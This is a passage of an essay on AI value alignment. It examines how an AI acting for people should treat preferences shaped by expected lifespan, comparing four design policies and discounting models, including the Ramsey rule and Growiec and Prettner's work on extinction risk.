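The problem is smaller if nearly all the possible versions of the bookkeeper agree. Probably few of them would want to torture cats, for example, so an AI could safely rule that out. Where they disagree, whoever chooses how to extrapolate her partly chooses her values.

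She could also treat her possible future selves as advisers she is free to overrule. Suppose she learned that after 3,000 years she would lose all interest in her children. She could conclude that they matter less than she thought, or see the change as a danger of living so long and try to prevent it. She could not work out which response is right just from knowing how she would change.

Yudkowsky calls an extrapolated wish more "distant" the harder it would be to explain to the person as she is now. The wishes of an 8,000-year-old could be very distant. He suggests that distant selves should have more power to stop things than to start them, since a warning of future regret deserves attention even when the reasons are hard to follow. But later in the essay he doubts that his rules about influence belong in the AI's initial design.

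### Four policies

Designers have at least four ways to deal with values that may depend on short lives.

| Policy | Best case | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep present values | Lives stay short, or people in long lives would want the same things | Long-lived people have to live by the wishes of short-lived ones |
| Treat values as conditional on circumstances | Longer lives change people's plans but not their goals | Nobody has evidence of how people respond to very long lives |
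| Idealize people as if they were long-lived | Haste would spoil decisions that last for centuries | People alive now get what would suit someone else |
| Let people revise their values as their lives lengthen | People learn from experience and can undo their mistakes | Some decisions cannot wait, and some mistakes are permanent |

Keeping present values requires the least guesswork, and people would recognise the result as their own. Yudkowsky objects that this would give the past a veto over the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800, and thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. An AI built to serve the values of 1800 might have prevented it.

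Under the conditional policy, an AI would learn rules such as "save more if you expect more years without pay" and apply them to whatever lifespan people had. An evolutionary version would define human values as the preferences humans evolved as a social species. Those preferences already lead people to adopt different norms in different conditions, so the AI would try to predict what people with the same nature would want if nobody aged.

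Basing an AI's objectives on evolved preferences at least makes the problem a scientific one, but those preferences can fit new conditions badly. A love of sugar helped people's ancestors when sugar was scarce, but it now makes many people ill. An AI could serve either the craving or the wish to be healthy, and evolutionary theory does not determine which it should choose. To decide, the AI would have to work out what people would want on reflection, which would still require assuming a lifespan.

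Idealizing people as long-lived makes the most sense for decisions with lasting effects, such as writing a constitution or settling other planets. People with 40 years left may accept a quick, poor solution because they want to see the results. Idealizing them this way is dangerous for everyday decisions, because the actual people will often die before they benefit.

The revision policy is closest to what Yudkowsky hoped for. He wanted the AI to give humanity breathing space to grow up, while people gradually decided more by direct vote. But revision could be slow and unequal, because many people who grew up expecting short lives would still be alive a thousand years later, perhaps with most of the wealth and votes. An AI that advised people throughout could also influence the changes in values it was supposed to wait for.

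### Values that long lives would create

Long lives would also produce values that depend on lifespan. People with 2,000 years left might refuse to ride a bicycle, drive a car or enter a burning house to save a stranger. They might avoid lifelong promises, keep grudges for centuries, or put off difficult conversations for decades. If some of these attitudes would disappear when lives became short again, those attitudes depend on lifespan as much as today's haste does.

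Everyone has some expectation about how long they will live, and it influences their values, so an AI cannot consult anyone free of that influence. This weakens the case for treating the long-lived person as the better judge. A 41-year-old might think a woman who has not left her house for 200 years has let fear ruin her life, while the woman might think the 41-year-old reckless. The woman's greater experience is a good reason to listen to her about things that take centuries to learn, but not a reason to trust her about how to spend a single summer.

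### Impatience, caution, children and legacy under each policy

A hypothetical woman has a hazard rate of 2.5% a year, which gives her 40 more years on average, and a pure time preference of 2%. Medicine may later lower her hazard rate to 0.05%, which would give her 2,000 years on average. The table shows how an AI acting for her would treat a payment to her in 30 years and a motorcycle trip with a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. In this example, she loses the whole payment if she dies first, and designers who idealize her as long-lived also suppose that she would have overcome her pure time preference.

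| | Keep present values | Conditional | Idealize as long-lived | Let her revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in 30 years worth $100 now, with 40 years left | $386 | $386 | $102 | $386 |
| The same, with 2,000 years left | $386 | $185 | $102 | $185 at first |
| Cost of the trip, with 40 years left | 0.8 days | 0.8 days | 73 days | 0.8 days |
| The same, with 2,000 years left | 0.8 days | 1.8 days | 73 days | 1.8 days at first |

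**Impatience.** The AI that keeps her present values would keep demanding $386 after the main reason for it had gone. The AI that idealizes her values would give up $100 today for $105 in 30 years, even if the medicine never arrived and she had only a 47% chance of living to collect the money. The conditional policy avoids both mistakes if the AI knows how much of her impatience comes from her risk of death. If designers let her revise her values, she could also decide later whether to keep the remaining 2%.

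**Caution.** An AI that idealized her might try to keep her off her motorcycle now, for the sake of years she does not have. If the AI instead let her revise her own habits, she might keep riding every week out of habit after medicine had given her 2,000 years, and die before she reconsidered. Because she could abandon excessive caution at any time but could not undo a fatal crash, an AI following the revision policy should at least tell her how much more life she now risks by riding.

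**Children.** Suppose she wants a child before she is 45 because her fertility will soon end. If medicine had also removed that deadline, a conditional AI would expect her to still want a child but no longer be in a hurry. An AI that idealized her might advise her to wait 50 years even though no such medicine existed, and she would never have a child. Revision works well for people who wait, since they can change their minds while still fertile, but nobody can reverse a birth. If every couple had a third child in their first century, later generations could have little room for children of their own.

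Suppose she also asks the AI to set up a scholarship in her name after she dies. A version of her with 2,000 years left might prefer to teach the students herself. An AI that acted on that preference would neglect the scholarship, and if she died at 82, it would have failed to do something she could no longer do herself. Following her wish for a legacy has little downside here, because she can cancel the scholarship if she goes on living.

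The conditional policy works best where the effect of lifespan can mostly be calculated, as with savings. For deeper changes, such as whether someone would still want children at age 300, letting people revise their own values is safer than guessing, as long as the AI protects them from irreversible mistakes in the meantime. The judgments of idealized long-lived people are most useful as advice on decisions that will bind others for centuries.

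### Discounting other people's welfare

So far the woman has been deciding about her own future. Many decisions that people might hand over to an AI affect everyone's future, and her risk of death is mostly irrelevant to those. If she might die before a reservoir is finished, she has a reason to value her own future drinking water less, but her town has no reason to value the water less, because someone else will drink it.

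Economists often set the discount rate for public projects with the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here *r* is the discount rate for money, and δ is the rate at which society discounts welfare itself. The other part allows for people growing richer, as in the standard model of private saving. In that part, *g* is the growth rate of spending, and η measures how quickly the value of extra spending falls as people spend more.

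If spending grows by 2% a year, η is 1.5 and δ is zero, the discount rate is 3%, and $100 of benefits in a century is worth about $5.00 today. If an AI learned from private choices that people also discount by 1% a year for their own risk of death, and added this to δ, the same benefits would be worth only $1.80, because the AI would be treating each person's death as if no one would be alive afterward to benefit.

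Extinction differs from individual death because no one would be left to benefit. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates the two risks in a model with a constant yearly individual risk of death *m* and a constant yearly risk of human extinction *M*. The model leaves out every other reason for discounting. Someone who cares only about herself multiplies the value of each further year by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) and doesn't care which risk kills her.

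Someone who cares equally about every member of her family line also counts births. With a birth rate *b*, the yearly factor becomes

(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

When the population is constant, births replace deaths, so (1 − *m*)(1 + *b*) equals 1 and only the extinction risk remains. The same is true in the long run for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare. Growiec and Prettner also consider a gene's chances of being passed on. A child carries only about half of a parent's genome, so births make up for only part of the loss when the parent dies. The table assumes an individual risk of 1%, an extinction risk of 0.1%, and, for genes, that births offset half of the individual risk.

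| What counts | Yearly discount rate | Weight on welfare in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| One person's own life | 1.1% | 33% |
| Copies of her genes | 0.6% | 55% |
| Her family line, or society | 0.1% | 90% |

In this sense, children protect people against what they would lose by dying early, since a mother may value what her daughter will enjoy after the mother's death. People who lived longer would need that protection less. The model does not show that people have children for this reason, and it assumes that people care about their descendants as much as about themselves, though many do not.

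The results also mean that a society can stop discounting future people's welfare for individual deaths before lives get longer. With a constant population, that part of its discount rate should already be zero. Pure time preference is harder to defend here than in private life. The woman may spend her own money early because she likes to, but her taste for having things soon is a poor reason to give less weight to someone else's pain in 2150. Debunking undermines time preference most when people apply it to others' welfare, because they are then making a claim about what matters and not just expressing a taste.

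### Extinction risk and the incentive to prevent it

Growiec and Prettner infer from the extinction term that people who come to believe extinction is more likely should become more impatient and so invest less in the future. A project that will pay 100 in 50 years is worth about 95 today if the yearly extinction risk is 0.1%, but only about 37 if it is 2%. They think this could help explain why societies spend so little on preventing pandemics or making AI safe.

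They allow one exception, for measures that people believe will reduce the risk. That exception covers most of what people call prevention, because even very patient people have no reason to build a new vaccine factory if they think it would not make a pandemic less deadly. The model derives discount rates and does not include any decision about prevention.

Whether a greater danger weakens the case for prevention depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose every future year of humanity is worth the same. If the yearly extinction risk stays at 0.1% forever, humanity can expect another 1,000 years, and lowering the risk by 0.05 percentage points would add 1,000 more. If the risk stays at 1% forever, humanity can expect only 100 years, and the same reduction would add about five. This smaller gain supports Growiec and Prettner's pessimism.

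But suppose the danger is concentrated in the next decade, perhaps because AI is new and poorly understood, and the risk afterwards will be 0.1% a year. Prevention is then worth more when the danger is greater. Removing a 20% chance of extinction during the decade is worth about 200 years, and removing a 40% chance is worth about 400. An AI that learned a single constant discount rate from people's choices could not tell these two situations apart.

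Longer lives would make extinction a larger share of each person's risk of death, though they would not change the extinction risk that a society should use. If a person's annual risk of death is 1% from individual causes and 0.1% from extinction, extinction accounts for about 9% of the total. If medicine lowered the individual risk to 0.05%, extinction would account for two-thirds. Even someone who cared only about herself would then gain more from preventing extinction than from avoiding all other dangers combined.
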